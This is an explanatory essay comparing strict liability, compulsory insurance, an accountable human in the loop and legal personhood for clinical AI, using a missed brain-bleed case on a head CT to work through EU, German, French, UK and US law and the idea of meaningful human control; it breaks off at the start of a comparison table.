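# Who answers for clinical AI: strict liability, compulsory insurance, the accountable human and legal personhood compared

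## The question, the legal terms and one example case

Clinical AI is software that learns from data and gives or carries out diagnoses, predictions or treatment decisions for patients. Hospitals use it to read scans, to estimate risks and to propose treatments. When it plays a part in an injury, the company that built it, the hospital that bought it and the clinician who worked with it may each point to the others. Lawyers and ethicists have discussed four legal regimes for such cases:

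- strict liability, under which a party pays for harm without proof that it was careless;
- compulsory insurance, a legal duty to hold cover for harm to others before making, selling or using a system;
- an accountable human in the loop, a named person who must approve or be able to stop an AI decision and who answers for it;
- legal personhood for the AI system, which would then hold rights and duties in law as people and companies do.

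Each regime has a different rule for who pays or who takes the blame, but it is less obvious whether any of them keeps medical decisions under human control.

### A bleed on a head CT

A patient arrives at an emergency department after a fall. A CT scanner takes X-ray images of the head in slices, and the hospital's AI tool checks them for bleeding inside the skull. The tool marks the scan as clear. A radiologist with a long queue looks at it briefly, agrees and signs the report. But the patient does have a bleed, and nobody treats it in time. The patient survives with permanent brain damage.

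In a second version of the case, the tool flags the bleed, but the radiologist mistakes the bright patch for a harmless flaw in the image, overrules the tool and signs the scan off as clear. The patient suffers the same injury.

In the missed bleed, the software and the radiologist both overlook the bleeding. In the overruled alert, the software correctly flags it but the radiologist dismisses the warning, which remains in the hospital's records. In both situations the patient suffers the same loss and the same radiologist signs the report.

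### Negligence, causation, strict liability and legal persons

A patient who sues after such an injury will usually allege negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care the law requires. The patient has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and thereby caused the harm. Doctors owe their patients this duty, and the standard of care they must meet is what a reasonably competent clinician would have done in the same situation. In the case of the missed bleed, much of the argument would be about what counts as the same situation. The patient's lawyer would show the scan to other radiologists and ask whether they see the bleed. The radiologist's lawyer would point out the queue and that the tool had cleared the scan. The hospital might face its own negligence claim for staffing the department too thinly or for buying a tool without trying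 it on local patients.

Both versions of the case fit this framework. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* summarises a legal statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group of judges and lawyers who set out how English law applies to new technology. In the UKJT's view, existing principles of negligence can cover harm from using AI and from failing to use it. The standard of care may change as the tools improve. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026), most legal experts still hold the professional responsible for the final decision when a tool only makes suggestions. But once a tool becomes part of ordinary good practice, a doctor may be negligent for ignoring it, so the decision to overrule the alert would be harder to defend than it would have been ten years ago.

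To decide factual causation, a court asks whether the patient would have avoided the injury if the defendant had taken proper care. If surgeons could not have prevented the brain damage even after a prompt diagnosis, the claim fails, however careless the reading of the scan. To decide legal causation, the court asks whether the link between conduct and harm is close enough, and a later event may break that link. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, discusses causation as one of the difficulties that AI creates. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* reports that defendants might argue that an AI output nobody predicted is an intervening cause. The developer of the CT tool could also argue that the radiologist's signature broke the chain of causation.

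Negligence leaves some injured patients without a claim. According to the Law Gazette, respondents to a consultation on the UKJT's statement raised the case in which harm follows a reasonable decision to deploy AI. Strict liability can cover that case because the claimant need not prove carelessness. The form most relevant to software is product liability, which makes a manufacturer or another business in the supply chain liable for harm from a defective product. The patient must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The developer might therefore have to pay for the missed bleed even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. It would probably owe nothing for the overruled alert, since the tool found the bleed, unless the patient could show that constant false alarms had made the tool defective.

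A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold rights and duties in law, and so can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Human beings and companies are both legal persons. Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood* (2025) explains that AI systems had no such status in English law as of August 2025, and the UKJT's statement starts from the same premise, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The patient therefore cannot sue the CT tool and has to bring any claim against a person or organisation behind it. The Law Commission has warned of "liability gaps", cases in which no human being or organisation is liable for what an AI system has done.

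### Three kinds of clinical AI

How much is left for a person to control depends on what the software does by itself. In *Towards meaningful human control*, a 2020 summary of a longer article, Braun, Hummel and colleagues distinguish three ways AI can enter clinical decisions.

Some tools, including the CT tool, are advisory. They take in patient data and produce a statement for the clinician to consider, aiding the clinician much as a stethoscope or an ultrasound device does.

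Other tools also gather data and write records. A more integrated version of the CT tool might fetch the patient's earlier scans and blood results, draft the radiology report and file it in the health record. The clinician's job then shifts from forming a judgement to checking one. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (2026) examines official guidance on AI scribes, programs that write up consultations. It finds that health bodies make clinicians responsible for accurate notes, but that few of the documents specify how long a careful review should take or how a clinic should protect the time for it. Radiologists working through a queue of scans face the same problem.

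Finally, a system is called autonomous clinical AI if its output takes effect without a clinician reviewing the case. An autonomous version of the CT tool would issue the report on every scan it classed as normal, and the patient with the missed bleed would go home without a radiologist having seen the images.

The boundaries are less clear in clinical practice. A tool that its maker sells as advice comes close to deciding alone if the radiologist signs whatever it produces. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own judgement or the evidence contradicts it, makes this more likely.

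### Meaningful human control, from weapons to medicine

The idea that a person must do more than be present while a machine operates comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, argued that international law should oblige states to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control. The phrase spread quickly and became less precise. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that people were using it without the words "individual attacks", so it could refer to control over a weapon system, its critical functions or a single strike. The same ambiguity exists in hospitals, where a radiologist may have full control over one report but no control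 over the tool's alarm threshold or the length of the queue.

The most influential attempt to define meaningful human control comes from philosophy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, began from the observation that being in the loop is not enough. Someone whose task is to press a button when a light goes on is in the loop, but lacks the information and options to influence what happens. Someone else may have real causal influence but not understand what the system can do. They drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. If an autonomous system is part of the process through which people act, these two requirements can apply to the system as well, which gives two necessary conditions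 for meaningful human control.

The first is tracking, which requires a decision-making system to respond demonstrably and verifiably to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and devices lie between the human being and the effect. The idea draws on Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, in which a belief has to follow the facts, so that if the facts were different, the belief would be different too. One example is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies and did well on its pictures, but was detecting snow in the background and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

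The second condition, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Tracing can lead back to an earlier decision, as it does with a drunk driver who could not steer properly when the crash happened but had chosen to drink.

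A system is under meaningful human control when it responds to the relevant human reasons and its actions can be traced to people who understand the system and their own role.

In the missed-bleed case, tracking requires the system to report blood in the skull when it is present and not when it is absent. If the tool had learned to associate bleeds with one type of scanner and this patient was scanned in another, it would have the same fault as the wolf detector. A single miss does not prove such a fault. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) accepts that no system is perfectly reliable and that people must set a reasonable threshold for its purpose. It also points out that the machine need not respond to every reason itself, because the human parts of the system can do so. The radiologist was there to catch what the tool missed. If the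 queue left only seconds for each scan, the system as a whole responded to the reason for speed but hardly at all to the reason for looking closely. In the overruled-alert case, the tool did track the bleed, and the failure was on the human side.

Tracing may fail in the missed bleed even though the radiologist's name is on the report. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use. Similarly, the developer of the CT tool may know that it misses thin bleeds but assume that radiologists will find them, while the radiologist may accept responsibility for the report but believe that the tool rarely misses anything. On this account, the tool is then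 outside meaningful human control, even if a qualified person approved every report.

The definition has a weakness as a standard for judging laws, because it does not specify whose reasons count. Its authors concede that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends. A manager who wants a short queue above all else, and who knows the harm this can cause, could satisfy both conditions.

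Medicine adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" later than the weapons debate did, and used it loosely. Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023), in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health*, searched five databases up to September 2021, added a collection of AI ethics guidelines, and found 42 health-related records that used the concept, the earliest from 2016. They coded 168 passages under headings such as who exercises control, for what purpose and when. Under every heading, most passages were coded "unspecified" (between 103 and 161 of the 168). Twenty-eight of the 42 records gave the concept no more than one or two paragraphs, and only eight mentioned tracking or tracing. Passages that identified who was in control mostly named clinicians (25 passages), while five named patients and four named designers. The search is now five years old and favoured texts that used the exact phrase,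 so it is better evidence of how the term has been used than of current practice.

Hille and colleagues therefore warn that a hospital or regulator may use the words "meaningful human control" as a seal of approval, and that people may then assume a system's use is justified without asking whether it is right in that setting. They call this the labelling gap. A system can be under meaningful human control and still be irresponsible to use. More recent writers have tried to define the concept for clinical use. In *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) require, among other things, that a radiological diagnosis must not rest solely on whether a finding was flagged, and that the radiologist keep the authority to read the image against the patient's history. The radiologist in the CT case had that authority in both versions, but she lacked time in the one where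 the bleed was missed.

### The 2020 test for legal regimes

In a 2020 article, Braun and colleagues listed all four regimes as examples under discussion: strict liability, the "e-Person", obligatory insurance for the use of AI, and a mandatory human in the loop who would also be accountable for the decision. They did not choose among the four, but proposed assessing new legal regimes by whether they promote meaningful human control.

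They added that none of the regimes would be enough alone. Liability mostly applies after an injury, but a hospital has to decide beforehand whether a tool is fit for use. They therefore called for validation and certification of algorithms and developers to complement the legal regimes. Before approving a system, a regulator could, for instance, require evidence that it reliably improves patient outcomes, that its risks have been properly assessed and that its training reduces bias. For the CT tool, this would mean testing how well it detects thin bleeds before hospitals use it.

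Their understanding of control is somewhat stricter than the philosophical one. They want humans to supervise and approve important clinical choices, which seems to rule out autonomous clinical AI for anything serious. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would let a system act without case-by-case approval, provided that people confine it to circumstances it can handle and somebody with the right understanding answers for the choice. An autonomous CT reader limited to scans on which it has proved reliable might meet their conditions but not the stricter requirement. The 2020 paper described the notion as attractive but "somewhat fuzzy", and two of its authors, Hummel and Braun, later co-wrote the review that warned against using the notion as a label.

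### Responsibility gaps

The search for new regimes stems from the worry that harm may occur for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004, arguing that responsibility requires knowledge and control, that learning machines take both away, and that society must therefore give up either the machines or the responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that "responsibility" covers several things, each of which AI can damage separately, and they distinguish four gaps.

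A culpability gap exists when something has gone wrong and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. In this case, the developer tested the CT tool properly, the hospital bought a product with good results, and the radiologist relied on a program that had been right a thousand times.

Moral accountability is the duty to explain one's reasons to other people. A gap in moral accountability arises, for example, when a doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis because the software that produced it is opaque even to its designers. The radiologist could tell the family only that the tool had found nothing and that she had agreed.

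Public accountability is the corresponding duty of public bodies towards citizens. A gap in public accountability arises if a public hospital cannot explain its choice of tool because the error rates are a supplier's trade secret.

Active responsibility is responsibility for preventing future harm. It fails when the people who design, buy or use a system do not see prevention as their task, or lack the ability or motivation to do it. For example, engineers may improve a test score without asking how a tired radiologist will use the result.

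Some writers doubt that AI creates a new problem. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and that society tolerates this as long as builders have kept the risk as low as is technically feasible. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2023) goes further and denies that AI systems undermine how we assign responsibility at all. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept some culpability gaps, but object that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for AI, as engineers have for bridges. Omeljančiuk and colleagues address a related objection, that hospital teams have always shared responsibility. They answer that each team member can in principle explain their contribution, whereas nobody may be able to reconstruct how an opaque program reached its output.

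The CT case gives the sceptics some support, because a radiologist can read a head scan without the tool and check the tool's output against the image. An expert cannot check a program that predicts a patient's risk of dying within a year in this way. In the CT case, the greater danger is perhaps that the radiologist may take the blame, rather than that nobody is culpable. The radiologist would then be what Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, call a liability sink, a person who absorbs legal liability for a system they could not really control.

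Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are also wary of "legal solutionism", their term for the belief that new legal rules alone will solve the problem. New liability rules, such as strict liability and electronic personhood, may close the compensation gap but draw attention away from the other gaps. A company that can easily afford the damages may change nothing. Liability also depends on provable harm, so a radiologist who signs a hundred scans almost unread incurs no liability if none of them contains a bleed.

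### Three questions for each regime

Because "responsible" has so many meanings, it helps to put three narrower questions to each regime.

1. Who acted? This concerns the events. In the missed bleed the tool produced a wrong output and the radiologist signed a wrong report. Further back, an engineer set the alarm threshold and a manager set the staffing.
2. To whom does the law attribute the act? The answer can differ from the first. Courts commonly treat an employee's mistake at work as one for which the employer is liable, so the radiologist's signature may count against the hospital. For the tool's output there are several candidates. Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, hold that an AI system may cause harm but cannot own the deed, since it has no awareness of itself as the one who decides, and that the duties must therefore fall on the people who shaped or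 used it. Advocates of legal personhood would let the law attribute the output to the system.
3. Who must answer? Answering may mean paying damages, explaining oneself to the patient or facing a professional tribunal, and these need not fall on the same party. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020) stresses that moral accountability can exist without legal liability and the other way round.

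The person who acted, the party the law holds responsible and the party that pays can all be different, most clearly when there is insurance. After the missed bleed, the radiologist has acted, the law may attribute her act to the hospital, and an insurer that neither handled the scan nor chose the tool may pay. The payment helps the patient. Assessing human control also requires asking whether the duty to answer also extends to someone who could have changed the tool, the staffing or the reading before the patient arrived.

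## Strict liability in statutes and legal argument

Strict liability can fall on the manufacturer of an AI system or on its operator, the person or organisation that controls the risk of running the system and benefits from its use. A manufacturer pays because its product was defective, so it has a reason to improve design, testing and updates. An operator pays because the system caused harm while under its control, even if the system had no defect, so it has a reason to choose tools carefully and watch how staff use them. For the CT tool, the manufacturer is the developer and the operator would most likely be the hospital. EU legislators have so far enacted only manufacturer liability. Operator liability for AI remains a proposal, although French courts have long applied something close to it to hospital equipment.

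### The EU directive and its starting date

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) replaces rules from 1985. In the Official Journal text that Lexaris reproduces, it applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still apply to products from before that date, so neither set of rules covered a product launched on 9 December. *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853*, a correction published in the Official Journal on 7 May 2026, changed "after 9 December" to "after 8 December" in the German text so that the directive covers that day too.

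The old rules therefore still apply as of 5 December 2026, and they will continue to apply to a CT tool that went on sale in 2025, even if it misses a bleed in 2028. A substantial modification, whether through a software update or the system's own continuous learning, can change that because the modified version counts as a new product.

### Software as a product

The directive covers software whether a hospital installs it on its own machines, uses it through the cloud or pays for it by subscription. It treats the developer as the manufacturer. It excludes free and open-source software developed and supplied outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

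Information does not count as a product, which could complicate liability for diagnostic tools, because the CT tool gives the radiologist information, in this case that it found no bleed. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Krone* that a newspaper containing harmful health advice was not a defective product. A developer might argue that a wrong result is bad advice of the same kind. This argument looks weak because, although the directive's preamble excludes the content of files such as e-books, it recognises that software can cause damage through its execution, and the CT tool computes a new answer for each patient.

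Hospitals can become manufacturers too. The definition includes anyone who makes a product for their own use, so a hospital whose data scientists write their own bleed detector is liable as its manufacturer once the hospital starts using it, even if the hospital is publicly funded. A hospital can also become liable as a manufacturer by substantially modifying a tool outside the developer's control, for example by retraining a bleed detector to look for strokes as well. Product safety law sets the threshold for a substantial modification. Where it sets none, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and must also create or increase a hazard.

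If the developer is based outside the EU, the patient can sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative as well.

### Defects in a system that learns

Under Article 7 of the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The standard is what the public at large is entitled to expect, regardless of what the individual patient or radiologist believed. Courts must consider all the circumstances, and several of those listed in the article are directly relevant to clinical AI.

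One factor is reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse. The preamble gives the example of a machine operator whose concentration lapses. A developer who knows that radiologists work through long queues can hardly defend a design that is safe only if they study every image afresh. It also cannot rely on a warning in the manual that the tool may miss thin bleeds, because a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe.

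Courts must also consider how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. If the CT tool adjusts itself to one hospital's scans and gradually stops recognising a rare type of bleed, the developer cannot avoid liability by saying that nobody programmed the change.

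If a product is meant to prevent damage, its failure to do so counts towards a finding that it is defective. The preamble's example is a smoke alarm, and a tool that hospitals buy to detect bleeds is similar.

A wrong output is not automatically a defect. Every detector misses some bleeds, and the directive sets no tolerable error rate. A court could compare the CT tool with the accuracy its maker advertised, with competing tools or with radiologists working unaided, and each comparison might lead to a different result. An older product does not become defective just because a better one arrives.

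Once a court has found a product defective, however, courts may treat others as defective because they belong to the same production series. Copies of a software version are identical, so one patient's successful claim could help patients at every hospital running that version.

### Disclosure and presumptions

The burden of proof stays with the patient, but the directive lightens it in two stages.

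If the patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form. For the CT tool, the patient might ask for test results on thin bleeds, complaints from other hospitals and the record of recent updates.

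The court then applies a set of presumptions. It must presume a defect if any of these conditions holds:

- the developer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the patient shows that the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of damage;
- the patient shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

If the defect is established and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from it, the court must presume the causal link.

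A further presumption applies to complex cases. If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, the patient need only show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. The preamble mentions machine learning, innovative medical devices and cases in which a claimant would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The patient does not have to explain those workings even to show that proof is excessively difficult. This presumption suits the missed bleed better than the one for obvious malfunctions, which the preamble illustrates with an exploding glass bottle. The developer may rebut any of the presumptions.

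Such a lawsuit can make a company explain an otherwise opaque product, but the disclosure rules apply only to the parties to the case. If the patient sues only the developer, national law determines whether the hospital must hand over its staffing rosters and reading times, which would be the best evidence of whether the radiologist had real control.

### Defences and the manufacturer's control

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. But this defence fails if the defect comes from software, an update, the lack of an update needed for safety, or a substantial modification, provided the cause is within the manufacturer's control.

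Under Article 4 of the directive, a manufacturer has control if it carries out, authorises or consents to the supply of components and updates or the modification of the product. It also has control if it can supply updates, itself or through someone else. A developer can therefore have legal control of the CT tool even if nobody in the company checks how well it performs. Such control would not satisfy the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control.

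The developer can also use the development risk defence if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge, while the product was under its control, was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the developer knew. If the CT tool fails on images from one common type of scanner, the defence should not succeed, because a trial with that scanner would have revealed the problem. The defence is more likely to succeed for a learning system whose failure no available test could have exposed.

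Article 13 is probably the most important provision for the radiologist. When a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the third party's contribution does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. In the missed bleed, the developer could not pay less because of the hurried signature. It could still deny that the defect caused the harm, and national law may let it recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards. Neither contracts nor national ceilings may limit the patient's claim. The claim lapses ten years after the product's release, or after 25 years if an injury is slow to appear.

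### Germany and the other member states

Each EU member state has to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, because an EU directive does not apply directly between a patient and a company. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted their laws by 17 August 2026, while Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden had published bills.

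Germany has since transposed the directive. The federal government's bill of 25 February, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), was the first comprehensive reform of German product liability since 1989. In *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, the law professor Christiane Wendehorst (2026) advised parliament that the bill changed the directive's wording and structure considerably but sought to transpose its substance one-to-one. BVMed, the medical technology industry's association, noted in its presentation *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) that the reform abolishes liability caps, and in April still expected parliament to finish by the end of May. The Bundestag passed the act on 8 October, and it was officially published on 27 October, as Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue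 Produkthaftung*. It takes effect on 9 December.

The German act covers apps, cloud services and AI systems. In *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), Nicolas expects the act's practical effect to become clear only with the first judgments, since courts have not yet decided which software errors justify damages. The German draft, like most others, kept the development risk defence. It also left certain medicines to the liability rules of the Medicinal Products Act, so a patient injured by a drug may have to sue under a different statute from one injured by the software that recommended it.

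Inside Privacy reports that Finland's draft contained no development risk defence. A Finnish patient's claim against the developer of a learning system would therefore be somewhat safer than a German patient's. Denmark proposed an additional liability for distributors unless they prove that they were not negligent. Januschewsky found no government bill before Austria's parliament on 4 December, five days before the deadline.

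### Why the hospital's service falls outside

The directive does not apply to services as such, so it does not cover the scan readings that a radiologist and her hospital provide. It makes an exception for digital services that a product needs to work, which count as components if they are within the manufacturer's control. The online connection through which the CT tool receives its updates might qualify.

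In the leading case, Thomas Dutrueux was burned during surgery at the university hospital in Besançon on 3 October 2000 because the heated mattress beneath him had a faulty temperature control. A French administrative court ordered the hospital to pay although it had done nothing wrong. The hospital appealed, and France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the 1985 directive allowed hospitals to be held liable without fault.

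On 21 December 2011, in *Centre hospitalier universitaire de Besançon v Thomas Dutrueux*, the Grand Chamber held that the directive covers producers, not service providers that use a defective product they did not make, as Agence Europe reported in *Product Liability Directive not at odds with national regime implicating service providers* (2011). Member states therefore remained free to make hospitals pay without fault when products used in treatment failed, according to the court's press release *La responsabilité d'un établissement public de santé* (2011). The Conseil d'État's decision *N° 327449* (2012) then upheld the award against the hospital and left open claims against the mattress's producer.

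The ruling interpreted the old directive, but its reasoning should carry over, since the new one also excludes services and leaves national liability on other grounds untouched. Hospitals and clinicians therefore remain subject to national law, mostly negligence. France already applies a stricter rule, close to operator liability, which makes hospitals liable for equipment they chose and maintained but did not build. It is less certain whether French courts would treat a missed bleed as an equipment failure, like Dutrueux's overheating mattress, because a radiologist can disagree with the software's diagnosis, whereas Dutrueux was under anaesthetic and nobody had reason to question the mattress.

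### Operators in the 2019 and 2020 proposals

In its 2019 report *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies*, the European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies recommended strict liability for technologies that people operate in non-private environments and that may typically cause significant harm. The group said this liability should fall on the operator, meaning the person who both controls the risk and benefits from the operation.

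The group recognised that several parties may share control, and it distinguished two kinds of operator. The frontend operator mainly decides on the use of the technology and benefits from it. The backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides essential support. In the group's view, strict liability should fall on whichever of them has more control over the risk. In the CT case, the hospital decides which scans go through the tool, while the developer may set the alarm threshold remotely and retrain the model every month. The case for holding the developer liable gets stronger as it does more remotely.

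The group also said that if software does work an assistant would otherwise do, its operator should be liable for it as for a human assistant. The standard is human performance until machines outperform people, and then the performance of comparable technology that the operator could be expected to use. Under this approach, a hospital would answer for the CT tool much as it answers for a junior radiologist, without a new category of risk.

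The European Parliament adopted its resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) on 20 October by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. The resolution asked the Commission to propose a regulation on operator liability and attached a draft. The draft kept the distinction between frontend and backend operators, but made all operators of a system jointly and severally liable, so the injured person could claim the whole sum from any of them. The operators would then divide the cost according to their degree of control. A backend operator that was also the producer would answer under product liability law instead.

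Operators would have been strictly liable for harm from high-risk systems, as the law firm CMS explained in *Regulating high-risk AI*. Only force majeure would have excused them, not proof that they had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. They would also have had to carry insurance. Compensation would have been capped at €2 million for death or injury to health and €1 million for damage to property or significant immaterial harm that led to economic loss. A patient with permanent brain damage may need more than €2 million for lifelong care, and the 2024 directive does not permit such a cap.

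For systems outside the high-risk list, the draft presumed the operator's fault, but the operator could avoid liability by showing that it had selected a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and kept it up to date. An advisory CT tool might well have fallen into this group. This rule therefore gave operators a direct legal incentive to supervise their systems, whereas under the high-risk rule even perfect supervision was no defence.

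#### Would the hospital and the physician both be operators?

Lexgo's *European Parliament proposal for a future oriented civil liability framework* summarises the definition of a frontend operator, which begins with a person who "exercises a degree of control over a risk". The hospital easily fits the definition because it buys the CT tool, decides where to use it, sets the radiologists' workload and gains from faster reporting.

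It is less clear whether a physician would be an operator. The draft defined control broadly enough to include influencing a system's input, output or results, and a radiologist who chooses which scan to submit may do that. But the definition also required a benefit from the operation, and a salaried radiologist may not qualify because she earns the same whether or not the hospital uses the tool. The draft's preamble supports this reading, since a mere user would be liable under the regulation only if they qualified as an operator. An independent radiologist who buys the tool for her own practice would qualify. If she used it under contract with a hospital that had configured it, both might be operators, and the patient could sue either for the full amount.

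If every user counted as an operator, a junior doctor would be jointly liable for a system that the hospital selected, and could become a liability sink. If only organisations counted, the person nearest to the patient would have only the ordinary duty of care.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive instead of adopting Parliament's model. The directive would have kept liability based on fault but made it easier to prove. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's breach of duty had caused the AI's output.

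The proposal would have done little for the patient in the CT case. Its preamble excluded harm that follows from a human assessment when the AI only gave advice, on the grounds that one can then trace the damage to a human act. That reasoning assumes that the person who signs is in control, which automation bias gives us reason to doubt.

The Commission announced the withdrawal on 11 February 2025. According to Law360's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (the EU Product Liability Directive)*, the product liability rules are likely to be the main benchmark for AI in the foreseeable future. Operator liability still appears in academic advice. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study for Parliament's legal affairs committee, Andrea Bertolini recommended strict liability for high-risk AI, with claims directed at one clearly identifiable party. His recommendation did not begin a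 legislative procedure.

### The United Kingdom and the United States

English law has strict product liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the EU's 1985 directive. The Act defines a product as "any goods or electricity", including components of other products. Software inside a CT scanner is therefore covered as part of the scanner. A standalone program that the hospital downloads may not be covered, because English courts have been reluctant to treat software without a physical medium as goods. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's 2026 statement explains existing law and cannot change the Act, so patients are still safer relying on the negligence principles in that statement when a claim concerns standalone clinical software. The Law Commission has been reviewing the product liability regime since 2025.

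The same CT tool could thus expose its developer to strict liability in Munich but only to negligence liability in Manchester. A developer selling in both cities would probably not build two versions, so English patients may benefit from tests it runs because of German law.

In the United States, product liability is mainly state law, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. Strict liability for design defects also resembles negligence in many states, which ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced foreseeable risks. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, makers of drugs and medical devices generally satisfy their duty to warn patients by warning the physician. For clinical AI, this doctrine shifts responsibility towards the clinician, whereas under the EU directive a manufacturer cannot avoid liability for an otherwise defective product by giving a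 warning.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue developers for harm from defective design or inadequate warnings. Organisations that deploy a system could also be liable if they substantially modified or intentionally misused it. A hospital that used the CT tool as intended would remain under state malpractice law, much as a European hospital remains outside the directive. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

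### Physician, hospital and manufacturer as a common enterprise

All these rules require somebody to separate the manufacturer's part in an injury from the hospital's. Common enterprise liability would spare the patient that task. David Vladeck's *Machines Without Principals* (2014) proposed it for driverless cars. If a court could not attribute an accident to one company, the firms that designed, programmed and built the car would be jointly liable because they pursued a common aim, and nobody would have to assign each element of wrongdoing to a particular firm.

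Hannah Sullivan and Scott Schweikart (2019) discussed the same approach for medicine in *Are Current Tort Liability Doctrines Adequate for Addressing Injury Caused by AI?* The clinician, the hospital and the AI's manufacturer would form the enterprise. A patient whose bleed was missed could then claim from the group without finding out whether a bad threshold in the AI, an overloaded department or a careless clinician caused the error.

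Joint liability is clearly better for the patient, but it is less clear that it improves control of the tool. Vladeck's companies choose their partners and can write contracts about testing and cost. A radiologist in a large hospital usually chooses neither the tool nor its maker, has no access to its code and cannot bargain over her share of the damages. Including her in the enterprise would make her answer for things she had no power over. Limiting the enterprise to the hospital and the developer would avoid this, and they could agree in advance who monitors the error rate and who can switch the tool off. Joint liability gives them a reason to agree on this but does not require them to.

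### Does the party that pays keep control?

The main argument for strict liability is that someone who must pay for every injury, even after taking reasonable care, will look for every precaution that costs less than the injuries it prevents. On this view, the law should make the party with the most influence over the risk pay. The 2019 expert group followed this logic by basing liability on control, and the 2024 directive keeps developers liable for later defects for as long as they can update their software.

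The objection is that strict liability makes a developer pay damages without requiring it to supervise its CT tool. The developer can budget for the damages, raise its prices and leave the tool as it is. The directive's preamble states that the directive does not require developers to provide updates. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's warning about legal solutionism applies here.

Linking liability to control also gives developers an incentive to stop maintaining medical software, since a developer that gives up the ability to update its tool may avoid liability for defects that arise later. This incentive is limited because the developer remains liable for defects present at release, and medical device law separately makes manufacturers responsible for safety throughout a product's life.

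That separate body of law is part of the answer to the objection. Product safety rules can require testing, record-keeping and monitoring, and breaching a mandatory requirement triggers the presumption of a defect. If such a rule required the CT tool to log its outputs, a developer that omitted the log would have a weaker case in court. The duty to supervise comes from regulation, and strict liability increases the financial risk of neglecting it. Braun and colleagues took a similar view in 2020, calling for certification alongside liability.

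Even this combination places more liability on the developer than on the hospital. Many of the conditions for meaningful human control in the CT case depend on the hospital, such as the length of the queue, the training of the staff and their freedom to disagree with the tool. A developer can set conditions in its sales contract, but it cannot hire another radiologist. Operator liability puts the cost on the hospital, which can. Economists have tried to model how strongly either party would respond, which depends on prices, error rates and the quality of evidence.

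### The CT case under strict liability

The outcomes for the two versions of the case vary with the rule, assuming that prompt treatment would have prevented the injury.

| Rule | Missed bleed | Overruled alert |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 2024/2853 | The developer pays if the tool was defective. | The developer pays nothing, unless constant false alarms or another fault made the tool defective. |
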